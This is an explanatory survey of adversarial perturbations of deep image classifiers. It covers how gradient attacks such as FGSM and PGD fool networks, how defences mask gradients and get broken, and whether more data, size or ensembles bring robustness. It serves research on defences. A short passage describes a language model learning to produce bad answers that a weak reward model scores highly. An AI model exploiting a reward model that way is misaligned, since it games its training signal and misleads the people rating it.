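# Will ensembles and better generalisation make deep networks robust to adversarial perturbations?

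## What adversarial perturbations are and how robustness is measured

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to make a machine-learning model give a wrong answer without changing the correct one. The usual setting is image recognition with a deep network, which has many layers of simple units whose connection weights are learned from examples. Someone who knows how the network's output depends on each pixel can take a photograph it labels correctly and shift thousands of pixels by amounts too small for a person to notice. The network then gives the photograph a different label, often with high confidence.

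Researchers disagree about whether this weakness will go away by itself. Some expect it to fade as networks generalise better (roughly, as they do better on examples outside their training data), grow larger, or work in ensembles, which combine the outputs of several predictors. Others hold that it follows from the geometry of high-dimensional spaces or from what training rewards, in which case more progress of the same kind will not remove it. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026), a theory paper, defends this structural view.

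The subject took its present shape when Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, went looking for the nearest misclassified neighbour of an image. For an image x and a wrong label l, they searched for the change r of smallest Euclidean length such that the network labels x + r as l and every pixel value stays between 0 and 1. The exact problem is hard, so they settled for approximate answers from a standard optimiser. Those were good enough. For every network and every image they tried, they found a changed image that people could hardly tell from the original and that the network got wrong. Random noise does far less damage. On MNIST, a collection of small pictures of handwritten digits, noise with a standard deviation of 1 left the digits barely legible, and a network still read 51% of them correctly. Adversarial changes with a standard deviation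 of about 0.06 brought accuracy to 0%. (Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, notes that Battista Biggio and co-workers did concurrent work on such attacks and published it earlier in 2013.)

The result was strange because the networks were otherwise good. Two of the small ones misread only about 1.6% of fresh test digits, and Szegedy and colleagues asked how a network that generalises well could fail on images so close to ordinary ones. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) reports that early guesses blamed the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks, perhaps together with too little averaging over models and too little regularisation (restraints that keep a network from fitting its training data too closely). The hope that ensembles and better generalisation would cure the problem therefore dates from early work on it.

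### Threat models

A claim of robustness means little without a threat model, a statement of what the network is supposed to withstand. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) divides the threat model into the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The goal may be to cause any wrong answer (an untargeted attack) or one particular wrong answer (a targeted attack).

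Researchers usually define an attacker's capabilities by a limit ε on the size of the perturbation δ, which can be measured in different ways. Under the pixel-wise or ℓ∞ bound, no input value may change by more than ε. Digital images commonly store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a bound of 8/255 lets every value change by up to eight steps. The Euclidean or ℓ2 bound limits the overall length of the perturbation, √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δₙ²), whether the attacker changes many pixels or a few. On CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes, researchers commonly use ℓ∞ = 8/255 or ℓ2 = 0.5. Each of these limits allows some perturbations that the other forbids. A perturbation that changes all 3,072 input values by 8/255 has a Euclidean length of about 1.74, well over 0.5, while an ℓ2 limit of 0.5 allows a single value to change by half its range.

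Both bounds only roughly capture whether the correct answer stays the same. In an MNIST example from Goodfellow, a 4 and a 9 are only 2.83 apart in Euclidean distance, while a 4 with uniform noise of at most 0.3 per pixel is 4.8 from the original and still legibly a 4. He calls the study of such bounded perturbations a toy game that is useful for basic research because it is clear and difficult, but has little direct relevance to practical security. Carlini and colleagues defend it by arguing that a network that cannot resist ℓp-bounded changes will almost certainly fail against a realistic attacker, though resisting them may not be enough.

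A white-box attacker knows the network's architecture, its weights and the details of any defence. This is the standard assumption, borrowed from cryptography, where designers assume that the enemy knows the system. The defender may keep secret any random numbers drawn afresh for each input, but not the distribution they come from. A black-box attacker knows less, and may only be able to send inputs and see the outputs. Even an attacker with no access to the target can attempt a transfer attack, by training a substitute network, computing perturbations against it and sending the results to the real target. Szegedy and colleagues trained networks on two halves of MNIST that shared no images. Perturbations made against a network from one half, scaled up to a standard deviation of 0.1, fooled a network from the other half 43% of the time, compared with 2.7% for random noise of the same size.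 Whether ensembles can help depends partly on why perturbations transfer.

### Why tiny changes can add up

Goodfellow and colleagues considered the simplest case in which small changes have a large effect, a linear model. It multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results to get a score, w·x. Adding a perturbation η changes the score to w·x + w·η. If no element of η may exceed ε in size, the attacker raises the score most by moving every input value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, so η = ε·sign(w). With n inputs and weights of average absolute size m, the score then rises by εmn.

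For a CIFAR-10 image, n is 3,072. With ε = 8/255, the score shifts by 8/255 × 3,072 × m, or about 96m. If the signs are random instead, most contributions cancel, and the typical shift is εm√n, or about 1.7m, when the weights all have the same size. Both perturbations change every pixel value by eight steps, but the one with chosen signs moves the score 55 times as far. This ratio is √n, so it grows with the size of the image. For a 299 by 299 colour photograph, it is about 518.

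A shift of 96m changes the answer if it moves the score across the decision threshold, and in practice it can. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a linear classifier (logistic regression) that told handwritten 3s from 7s with 1.6% error. Perturbations of 0.25 per pixel raised the error to 99%.

They went on to argue that deep networks fail for the same reason, because common designs behave in largely linear ways that make them easy to train. That argument is open to dispute, since *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) measured networks' behaviour along these attack directions and found significantly more nonlinearity there than along random ones. The arithmetic is sound for linear models, but it does not fully describe how a deep network responds to an attack.

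### Attacks that follow the gradient

The linear example does suggest a cheap attack. Training relies on a loss function L(θ, x, y), a number that says how badly a network with weights θ does on an input x whose correct label is y. The training procedure computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, that is, how the loss responds to a slight change in each of them, and adjusts the weights to lower it. An attacker holds the weights fixed, takes the gradient with respect to the input, and adjusts the input to raise the loss. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues does this in one step:

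x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

This is the most damaging perturbation that the ℓ∞ bound allows for logistic regression, and an adequate approximation of the worst case for a deep network. At ε = 0.25, it made one deep MNIST network misclassify 89.4% of the test digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in the wrong answers.

The gradient changes as the input moves, so several small steps usually do better than one large one. Projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the standard attack, repeats

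xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

where t counts the steps, α is the step size and Π is a projection, which returns any point that has strayed outside the permitted set to the nearest point within it. Under an ℓ∞ bound the projection simply clips each pixel value to within ε of where it started. Under an ℓ2 bound the step follows the gradient itself, scaled to a fixed length, and the projection shortens the perturbation when it grows too long. The search usually begins at a random permitted point.

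Such a search is not guaranteed to find the worst perturbation, because the loss surface has many separate peaks. To see how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The peaks it reached were far apart but had nearly equal loss, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better. This held up fairly well for the networks they studied, but against many later defences plain PGD missed many perturbations that would have succeeded.

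The same paper states adversarial training as a single optimisation problem:

min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over δ ∈ S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here S is the set of permitted perturbations and E denotes the average over images and their labels. The inner maximisation is the attack, which finds the perturbation that increases the current network's loss most. The outer minimisation is training, which chooses weights that keep the loss low despite that perturbation. Standard training has only the outer part, with δ fixed at zero. If training could drive the whole expression close to zero, no permitted perturbation would work, whatever method an attacker used. In practice PGD only approximates the inner maximum, so this guarantee is lost, but training this way has become the basis of the strongest defences against bounded perturbations.

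### Robust accuracy is an upper bound

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a model classifies correctly. True robust accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly under every permitted perturbation. Computing it exactly is NP-hard (intractable in the worst case) even for single-layer networks, as Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) point out in *RobustBench*. Researchers therefore run attacks and count the inputs that the model still classifies correctly. The attacks may miss perturbations that would fool the model, so the published figure is an upper bound on true robust accuracy, and better attacks can only lower it.

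Some methods prove a lower bound on robust accuracy, though it is often very loose. When it is close to the upper bound found by attacks, there is little doubt about the true value. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) reports an MNIST model that kept 93.96% accuracy under attack and had a proven lower bound of 93.32%. Most published figures have no proven lower bound.

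When measured robustness is too high, the most common cause is gradient masking, in which a defence deprives the attacker of useful gradients without removing the errors near the image. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences accepted that year at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine were claimed to withstand white-box attack, but none had a proof of robustness. Seven relied on masked gradients, and new attacks broke six of these completely and one partially, each under the threat model specified in the defence's own paper. The other two were both forms of adversarial training.

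The defences failed in different ways. One defence, thermometer encoding, replaced each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 became 1111110000. This encoding changes in jumps, so it has no usable gradient. In the original evaluation, the network kept 50% accuracy under attack at ε = 0.031. Athalye and colleagues reduced that to 0% by running the true encoding forwards and using a smooth approximation of it only to compute gradients. Other defences passed the image through long chains of computation in which gradients vanished or exploded.

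Randomness was the remaining source of trouble, and it matters most for the ensemble question, because some ensembles consist of several randomly altered passes through one network. If a defence f depends on a random draw r, the gradient for one draw says little about the next. The remedy, expectation over transformation, is to average:

∇ₓ E_r[f_r(x)] ≈ (1/k) · Σ ∇ₓ f_{rᵢ}(x)

with k independent draws r₁ to r_k at every step of the attack. For a defence that randomly switched off units inside the network, k = 10 was enough. Another defence resized and padded each image at random; its authors' best attack left 32.8% accuracy, and they had dismissed an attack over the full range of random choices as computationally impossible. Averaging brought the figure to 0.0%.

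Athalye and colleagues also listed symptoms that suggest masking: a one-step attack beats an iterative one, a black-box attack beats a white-box one, or random sampling finds errors that gradient search missed. Attacks should also succeed more often as ε grows, and they should always succeed when the perturbation has no limit.

### AutoAttack, RobustBench and attacks made to measure

Croce and Hein wanted a test that would catch most such failures without an expert to run it. Their AutoAttack runs four attacks and counts the network as failing on an input if any of them succeeds. Two are versions of PGD that start with large steps and halve the step size whenever progress stalls. One uses the ordinary cross-entropy loss, whose gradient vanishes when the network is almost certain of its answer, so multiplying all the output scores by a large constant makes this attack useless without changing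 any of the network's answers. The other therefore uses a ratio of differences between scores, which the constant doesn't affect. The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the answer. The fourth, Square Attack, uses random search guided by the output scores and needs no gradients.

Three defences, from Atzmon and colleagues (2019), Xiao and colleagues (2020) and Chan and colleagues (2020), show why testing against one attack is not enough. The figures are percentages of CIFAR-10 test images still classified correctly at an ℓ∞ bound of about 8/255.

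| Defence | No attack | PGD variant, cross-entropy | PGD variant, score ratio | FAB | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atzmon et al. | 81.30 | 79.67 | 41.16 | 40.73 | 47.99 | 40.22 |
| Xiao et al. | 79.28 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 |
| Chan et al. | 93.79 | 2.06 | 0.53 | 58.13 | 71.43 | 0.26 |

Someone who had tried only the first attack on the first defence would have reported almost perfect robustness. AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than originally reported for all but one of 49 non-random models from recent papers. The gap exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 models and 30 points for eight.

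RobustBench is a public leaderboard built on AutoAttack. Croce and colleagues admit only models that have usable gradients, give the same output every time, and run no optimisation loop while classifying, because no standard attack is reliable for other models. These restrictions make the ranking more reliable, but they exclude ensembles that use randomness when they classify, which are among the defences in dispute. The leaderboard also flags models on which Square Attack finds noticeably more errors than the gradient-based attacks did. It flagged the model of Xiao and colleagues, whose layers keep only their few largest values and set the rest to zero, which makes the gradients unreliable. Xiao and colleagues had reported 52.4% robust accuracy, but AutoAttack reduced it to 18.50%, and rerunning Square Attack from 30 random starts reduced it to 7.40%.

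AutoAttack and RobustBench remain the common reference in 2026, with known gaps. The RobustBench leaderboard leaves out the clean accuracies of comparable networks with standard training. *VanillaBench* (2026) supplies them, so that readers can see how much clean accuracy is lost in exchange for robustness. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, object to testing at a single perturbation size ε. When they varied the Euclidean bound on CIFAR-10, 17 defences moved by five or more places in the ranking, so which of two models is more robust may depend on the perturbation size.

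Even a good standard test is only a minimum requirement. An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the particular defence, and by 2020 nearly all new defence papers included one. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) took thirteen defences that had been tested this way, all from leading conferences, and circumvented every one with techniques already in the literature. Many of the original tests had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. No single strategy would have worked on all thirteen, and Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive testing cannot be automated. In his talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini describes a defence from a top security conference that had 92% clean accuracy and seemed to become more accurate under the attack in the original evaluation.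 He changed one character in the code so that the attack followed the gradient in the opposite direction, and accuracy fell to 5%.

Given this history, a report that an ensemble or larger network resists attack is evidence of robustness only if someone competent has tried to break that specific system and failed.

### Three meanings of "generalisation"

People on both sides appeal to generalisation, and they do not always mean the same thing by it.

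Clean accuracy on a test set measures ordinary generalisation, which is accuracy on new examples drawn independently from the same source as the training examples. Goodfellow observes that an attacker violates both conditions, because the attacker deliberately chooses unusual inputs and can repeatedly send one that works. High clean accuracy therefore does not imply high robust accuracy, and Carlini and colleagues even call robustness a measure of progress "orthogonal to performance".

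Generalisation to shifted data is accuracy on inputs that differ from the training data but were not chosen to mislead the model, such as blurred photographs or pictures from another source. This is a harder test, but it still measures average performance. Carlini and colleagues imagine a system that fails once in a billion random trials. A million trials would have about a 0.1% chance of revealing the fault, whereas an attacker would search for it deliberately. Croce and colleagues found that models with higher robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 also tended to have higher clean accuracy on corrupted, resampled and differently sourced versions of the data. But most of these models had been trained to be robust, and their clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 itself had often risen too, so the correlation does not show that better accuracy on shifted data makes a model robust.

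Robust generalisation is how well robustness on the training examples carries over to new ones. It can change separately from ordinary generalisation, even within one training run. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on attacked digits, its error on clean held-out digits levelled off while its error on attacked held-out digits was still changing, and they used this second error to decide when to stop training.

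Those who expect the weakness to fade rely on ordinary generalisation and generalisation to shifted data. They predict that a network that handles new and unfamiliar images well enough will also handle perturbed ones, without having trained on any. This prediction is more defensible when it rests on shifted data, because the networks of 2013 already did well on ordinary test data and were still vulnerable. Those who blame geometry or what training rewards accept that ordinary generalisation can be excellent, but argue that the vulnerability persists anyway. When they discuss the limits of adversarial training, the relevant sense is robust generalisation. More data or larger networks may well improve robust generalisation too, but if a network has already been trained against attacks, that improvement is not evidence that accuracy alone brings robustness.

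## The case that vulnerability is a symptom of limited generalisation

On this view, errors on adversarially perturbed images are ordinary mistakes. The network has learned a rule that agrees with the correct one on typical images but differs from it on nearby ones, because it had too few examples or too little capacity to learn a better rule. A network that learned the task properly would be robust without any special defence. The continued vulnerability of networks since 2013 is consistent with this view if robustness requires much more data and capacity than accuracy does, since networks could then pass ordinary tests long before they had enough of either to be robust.

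Few researchers defend the view without qualification, but many have relied on it. FAR.AI, an AI safety research nonprofit, wrote in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) that the safety community had often assumed robustness would come naturally as systems grew more capable and general. The hope is that a system that matches people at a task will have learned representations at least as good as theirs, and so will be no easier to fool. Whether human vision is itself robust is a separate question. The essay also suggests that attacks succeed because current systems are incompetent in ways their average scores hide, in which case making them more competent would fix the problem.

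FAR.AI found this view plausible but doubted it, mainly because of results in the board game Go. Its researchers had trained an adversary with less than 14% of the compute used to train KataGo, a superhuman Go program, and the adversary beat KataGo in 97% of games. The same exploit worked against other strong programs. Someone who blames incompetence can reply that KataGo is known to misjudge positions that need careful counting, so even a superhuman player may not fully understand the game. This reply defends the view but makes it harder to test, since any successful attack can then count as proof of incompetence. FAR.AI's essay gave a 20% chance that researchers would solve the problem before AI transforms society, a 45% chance that they would solve it afterwards and a 35% chance that they never would. It counted the problem as solved as long as nobody could practically exploit a system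 to catastrophic effect.

A reader replied in the essay's comments that poor robustness amounts to poor sample efficiency, meaning that a system needs more examples than it should to reach a given standard. The dispute concerned a common way of training language models, in which people rate a model's answers, a second network (the reward model) learns to predict the ratings, and the first model learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. A weak reward model gives high scores to some bad answers, and the first model will learn to produce them. But people then mark those answers down, and the reward model learns from the correction. Vulnerability therefore requires extra rounds of human labelling, and larger models tend to need fewer labels. FAR.AI's side answered that the number of rounds could be enormous if people had to correct most exploits individually. The reader's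 argument is also weaker outside this setting, because nobody is there to correct a finished image classifier when someone attacks it.

Image researchers have had a similar expectation, which Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) call "World 1" in *Discussion and Author Responses*. In World 1, a classifier relies heavily on a pattern that fits its training images by accident and does not help it classify new ones, and an attacker changes the classifier's answer by slightly altering that pattern. This is a bug, and less overfitting would remove it. Engstrom and colleagues accept that such bugs cause some vulnerability. Preetum Nakkiran, one of their commenters, had built a dataset on which standard networks stayed robust as long as the labels contained no errors and the networks did not overfit. But Engstrom and colleagues reject bugs as the whole explanation, because their experiments indicate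 that networks also rely on patterns that do generalise and that a small perturbation can reverse.

### How much more data robustness needs

If robustness is a matter of sample efficiency, it should be possible to count the samples. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, did so for an artificial problem. Each example is a list x of d numbers with a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The +1 class clusters around a point θ and the −1 class around −θ, so that

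x = yθ + σg

where g is Gaussian noise whose entries are independent and have variance 1. The point θ has length √d, so its entries have a typical size of 1, and σ is at most a constant times d^(1/4). In 3,072 dimensions d^(1/4) is about 7.4, so a single entry can carry much more noise than signal. A classifier can still tell the classes apart by adding up evidence from all the entries.

One training example x with label y is enough to learn an accurate classifier, which sets w = yx and classifies a new point x′ by the sign of w·x′. The signal in this score is θ·θ = d. The main noise term is the dot product of two independent noise vectors and has a typical size of σ²√d, which is also proportional to d when σ is proportional to d^(1/4). If the constant of proportionality is small enough, the signal exceeds the noise, and the classifier has at most 1% error with high probability.

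An attacker who can move every entry by ε can shift this score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. After one example, the weights are mostly noise of size about σ, so the shift is about εσd. This exceeds the signal d once ε is larger than roughly 1/σ, which is tiny when d is large. Averaging n examples reduces the noise in each weight to σ/√n, so the attack stops working when n reaches the order of ε²σ², or ε²√d. For a fixed ε (the theorem covers values up to 1/4), robust accuracy therefore requires on the order of √d examples, while clean accuracy requires one. For a CIFAR-10 image, √d is about 55, though the theorem does not specify the constant factor.

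No learning method can do much better. Schmidt and colleagues let θ be random and prove that with fewer than about ε²√d/log d training examples, every method has an expected robust error of almost one half, no better than a constant answer. In their proof, the best estimate of θ after n training examples has entries small enough that the attacker can subtract the estimate from every +1 input and add it to every −1 input. The two classes are then indistinguishable given the training examples. The same two perturbations work against every classifier trained on those examples, including any ensemble, so combining classifiers cannot make up for missing data in this problem.

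An important feature of the Gaussian problem supports the view that better generalisation will bring robustness. With enough data, standard training produces a robust classifier in this problem by averaging ordinary examples, without using any adversarial ones.

Real images may not behave this way, and Schmidt and colleagues show that the factor of √d does not hold for every distribution. In another artificial problem, every entry of x is +1 or −1 and agrees with the class pattern slightly more often than not. One example is again enough for clean accuracy, and linear classifiers again need many more for robustness. But a classifier that first rounds every entry to +1 or −1 undoes any perturbation smaller than 1 per entry, so it needs only one example to be robust as well. On MNIST, whose digits are nearly black and white, a rounding step greatly reduced the data that networks needed for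 robustness, but it made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

Experiments on real images showed clear signs of a data shortage. An adversarially trained network fitted the CIFAR-10 training images almost perfectly even under attack, but on test images its robust accuracy was only 47%, against clean accuracy of about 87%. On SVHN, a set of more than 600,000 photographs of house numbers, clean accuracy levelled off with far fewer training images than robust accuracy did. The robust networks in these experiments were trained against attacks, however, so the results concern robust generalisation and not standard training. *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* (2020) also finds cases where more data moves robust and standard models further apart.

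### How much larger networks would have to be

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, make a parallel argument about the number of adjustable weights, or parameters. They measure robustness by the Lipschitz constant L, the most that a function's output can change per unit of Euclidean distance moved by its input. When L is small, a short perturbation cannot change the output much. They prove that any model with p parameters that fits n noisy examples in d dimensions more closely than the noise warrants must have, leaving out logarithms and a factor for the noise,

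L ≥ √(nd/p)

About n parameters are enough for a network to fit n training examples with d input dimensions, but its Lipschitz constant L, which limits how much a small change in the input can change the output, is then at least of order √d. Reducing L to a constant that doesn't depend on d takes about nd parameters. For CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images of 3,072 values each, that is about 154 million parameters instead of 50,000.

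The proof relies on isoperimetry, a property of many high-dimensional distributions under which a function with a small Lipschitz constant takes nearly the same value almost everywhere. Suppose that the labels are random, +1 or −1. A nearly constant function cannot match both, so the chance that a function fixed in advance fits all n examples is at most about exp(−nd/L²). The chance that at least one of N such functions fits them is at most about N·exp(−nd/L²), which is tiny unless log N is at least about nd/L². A model with p parameters behaves like a family whose log N is roughly p, so p must be at least about nd/L², which rearranges into the law. The theorem also holds for mixtures of isoperimetric distributions. It assumes that the labels contain some noise, that the parameters are not extremely large, and that the function changes smoothly with the parameters.

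The law gives a necessary but not sufficient condition. To show that about nd parameters can be enough for a smooth fit, Bubeck and Sellke place a smooth bump of radius 1 over each training example, with a height equal to its label. On the distributions they consider, such as points spread evenly over a sphere, the training examples lie at least 1 apart, so the bumps do not interfere. But a new point will normally also lie at least 1 away from every training example, where the function outputs zero. The function fits the training examples smoothly but does not generalise to new ones. The theorem therefore shows that a large enough network can have a robust solution, but gives no reason to expect training to find it.

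Bubeck and Sellke compare their universal law of robustness with practice in a passage they call highly speculative. In experiments by Mądry and colleagues on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, robust accuracy after adversarial training jumped from about 10% to about 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached about 95% at 3 million. The law predicts that 1 to 10 million parameters are needed if the effective dimension of the digits, meaning the number of directions in which they really vary, is between 15 and 150. ImageNet has 14 million photographs of about 200,000 values each. Bubeck and Sellke guess that its effective dimension is a couple of orders of magnitude below 200,000, which gives a requirement of 10 to 100 billion parameters. The networks that people had trained robustly on ImageNet had 100 million to 1 billion. Robust ImageNet models might therefore be missing because nobody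 had built large enough networks.

This estimate depends almost entirely on the effective dimension. A study that Bubeck and Sellke cite puts that dimension at about 40 for ImageNet, which would lower the requirement to about 560 million parameters. Networks had already reached that size without becoming robust. Bubeck and Sellke doubt that such estimates apply to their setting, because a manifold of small radius behaves as if it had more dimensions, but they have no better measurement.

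The constants add to the uncertainty. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026), which extends the law to other kinds of data and to models with several outputs, restates the original theorem with a factor of at most 1/512 in front of the square root. Squaring that factor gives about 1/260,000, so if the isoperimetry constant is near 1, the theorem strictly rules out L below 1 only for models with fewer than about nd/260,000 parameters. The law describes how model size must grow with data and dimension, not how many parameters a particular dataset requires.

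The law of robustness also depends heavily on the assumption of isoperimetry. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) drops that assumption, and *Does Order Matter* (2026) reports that one of the resulting lower bounds, for any bounded data, is of order n^(1/d). With 50,000 images in 3,072 dimensions this is barely above 1, so that bound hardly constrains a real network. A developer can also avoid the law by stopping training once the fit reaches the noise level, which Bubeck and Sellke note had already worked in experiments. Training a small network to imitate a large one does not avoid it.

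An ensemble that averages k networks of p parameters each counts here as a single model with kp parameters. The minimum L therefore falls by a factor of √k, or about three for ten networks, but averaging is not guaranteed to reach that minimum.

### Theories from 2026 in which capacity helps

Bubeck and Sellke worked mainly with models that predict numbers, and *The Price of Robustness* (2026) extends the size argument to classifiers. Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Bigger Is Safer*, make a bolder claim, that capacity itself brings robustness. They study in-context learning, in which a language model picks up a task from examples in its prompt without changing its weights. In their mathematical version, each task is a linear rule with d coefficients, the model is a simplified one-layer transformer, and the attacker shifts the distribution of tasks by a distance of up to ρ. They bound the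 worst-case error by

ordinary error + C₁ρ√(d/m) + C₂ρ²/√N + smaller terms

where m is the width of each of the model's attention heads and N is the number of examples in the prompt. The attack that a model can safely withstand then grows as √m, so tolerating twice the shift takes heads four times as wide.

This differs quite a bit from adversarial perturbations of images, because the attacker changes which tasks arrive rather than altering pixels. The proof also introduces the crucial factor √(d/m) through an assumption about how the attention heads scale, whereas the regression formula to which Zhang and colleagues reduce the model does not contain m.

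A test of the idea on 21 real language models, with 0.1 to 7 billion parameters, flipped the labels of some of the prompt examples. A model's score was the largest share of flipped labels at which it stayed above 70% accuracy. Clean accuracy and this score had a correlation of 0.90. This is weaker evidence that competence brings robustness than it appears, because a model that starts below 70% scores near zero by construction, so the scoring rule itself produces part of the correlation. Size alone did not reliably predict robustness. In one family, a model with 3 billion parameters did slightly better than one with 7 billion.

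Other recent theoretical work finds that the effect of capacity depends on how the network is trained. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) proves that a two-layer image network can fit its training data completely and still have a small robust test error, if the signal is strong enough for the size of the perturbation. The result does not hold for larger perturbations, and the robustness comes from adversarial training. *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks* (2026), which uses a simplified mathematical description of very wide networks, notes that large, overfitted networks are often vulnerable and cites a 2024 result by Hao and Zhang that overfitting can make the error under attack grow without limit. Thériault's doctoral thesis, *Explaining Machine Learning and Memorization with Statistical Mechanics* (2024/2025), derives an exact formula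 for robustness in dense Hopfield networks, a simple kind of memory model, and finds that robustness changes with the learning regime. None of this work shows that a large image classifier with standard training will become robust.

### Errors on the data manifold and errors off it

Any errors that better generalisation removes may not be the ones that attackers use. In *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) examined where the errors lie. Very few of the possible arrangements of pixel values look like a letter or a face. Researchers often picture natural images as a thin curved surface, called the data manifold, within the much larger space of possible images.

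For most datasets nobody knows the manifold exactly, so Stutz and colleagues built a dataset whose manifold they knew. They took the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts and shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated them by a known procedure. After attacking an image in the usual way, they searched for the closest image that the procedure could have produced in the same font and class. This was nearly always the original image, so the attack had pushed it almost straight off the manifold. They got the same result with handwritten characters, although they could only approximate the manifold for those.

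They then designed attacks that stay on the manifold. Instead of changing an image's pixels directly, these attacks change the settings that generate it, such as rotation. The correct label stays the same. For real datasets, a trained generator supplied the settings. The results were recognisable variations, such as an 8 without its tail or a pullover without its collar, and they were much harder to find than ordinary adversarial perturbations.

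In networks trained on between 250 and 40,000 images, attacks that stayed on the data manifold succeeded less often as the training set grew and test error fell. This is expected because the data source could have produced the attack images itself, so errors on them are ordinary generalisation errors. The success rate of the usual pixel attacks barely changed with test error, except in networks with adversarial training.

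This is direct evidence that standard training on more data will not be enough, though it comes from small networks and simple images. The attacks could also change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, which might be large enough to hide modest gains. But Stutz and colleagues also measured the average perturbation size an attacker needed on photographs of faces, and reached the same conclusion.

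If poor generalisation is to blame, generalisation must therefore mean more than accuracy on new images from the same source. It must also include sensible behaviour on images that the source never produces. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) suggests that networks are far from achieving this. It finds that, in networks for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the images that a network confidently assigns to a class fill a space with orders of magnitude more dimensions than the natural images people would put in that class. The paper concludes that this mismatch will probably have to shrink before networks can be robust.

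### Errors in random noise

Adding random noise to a photograph moves it off the data manifold without any attacker, so a network's error rate on noisy photographs is a simple measure of how well it generalises there. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) found that this error rate largely predicts the size of the network's smallest adversarial perturbation.

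Take an image that the network classifies correctly and add independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to every value. Suppose that the network misreads a fraction μ of the noisy copies, and that the boundary between right and wrong answers is flat. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary matters, and that part is a single Gaussian number with standard deviation σ. The distance from the clean image to the boundary is therefore

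distance = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ)

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard Gaussian number falls below t. For an error rate of 1%, Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33, so the nearest error lies 2.33σ away. The dimension does not appear in the formula, but it does determine how far the noise itself travels. In 3,072 dimensions, typical noise has length σ√3072, or about 55σ. With σ = 0.1, a network that misreads one noisy copy in a hundred, at a distance of about 5.5, has an error only 0.23 from the clean image.

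Most test images in Ford and colleagues' experiments lay close to this prediction, on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, even though real networks do not have flat boundaries. In one ImageNet example, the network classified 0.1% of noisy copies as a miniature poodle. The formula predicted that the nearest such error would be at a distance of 0.246, and a targeted attack found one at 0.189. An untargeted attack, which accepts any wrong answer, found an error at 0.024. A theorem also shows that if a fraction μ of noisy images are errors, and μ is less than half, then at least half of all noisy images lie within −σ·Φ⁻¹(μ) of an error. This holds for any boundary shape, and a flat boundary is the most robust for a given error rate.

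Evidence from noisy images supports the diagnosis that vulnerability is a symptom of limited generalisation. The errors a network makes in noise roughly account for how far from an image attackers find adversarial perturbations, so there is no need to assume unusual pockets of error around each image. Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 improved accuracy in noise, and training on noisy images moderately improved robustness to attack. Several earlier defences that had only masked their gradients did not improve accuracy in noise.

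The same formula gives reason to doubt that better generalisation would cure the vulnerability. To push a flat boundary further away, a network must reduce its error rate in the same noise much faster than the distance grows.

| Distance to the nearest error | Compared with the first row | Error rate in noise σ |
|---|---|---|
| 2.33σ | 1× | 1 in 100 |
| 4.65σ | 2× | 1.6 in a million |
| 6.98σ | 3× | 1.5 in a trillion |
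| 23.3σ | 10× | about 10⁻¹²⁰ |

Progress in generalisation usually means cutting an error rate by some factor. Cutting the error rate in noise from 1% to 0.1% moves the boundary only from 2.33σ to 3.09σ, and each further tenfold cut gains less. Moving the boundary ten times as far away would require an error rate of about 10⁻¹²⁰, which is too low to check by testing. The network could also gain that distance by keeping its 1% error rate in noise ten times as strong, but starting from σ = 0.1, that means σ = 1, the full range from black to white, which would obscure a small photograph.

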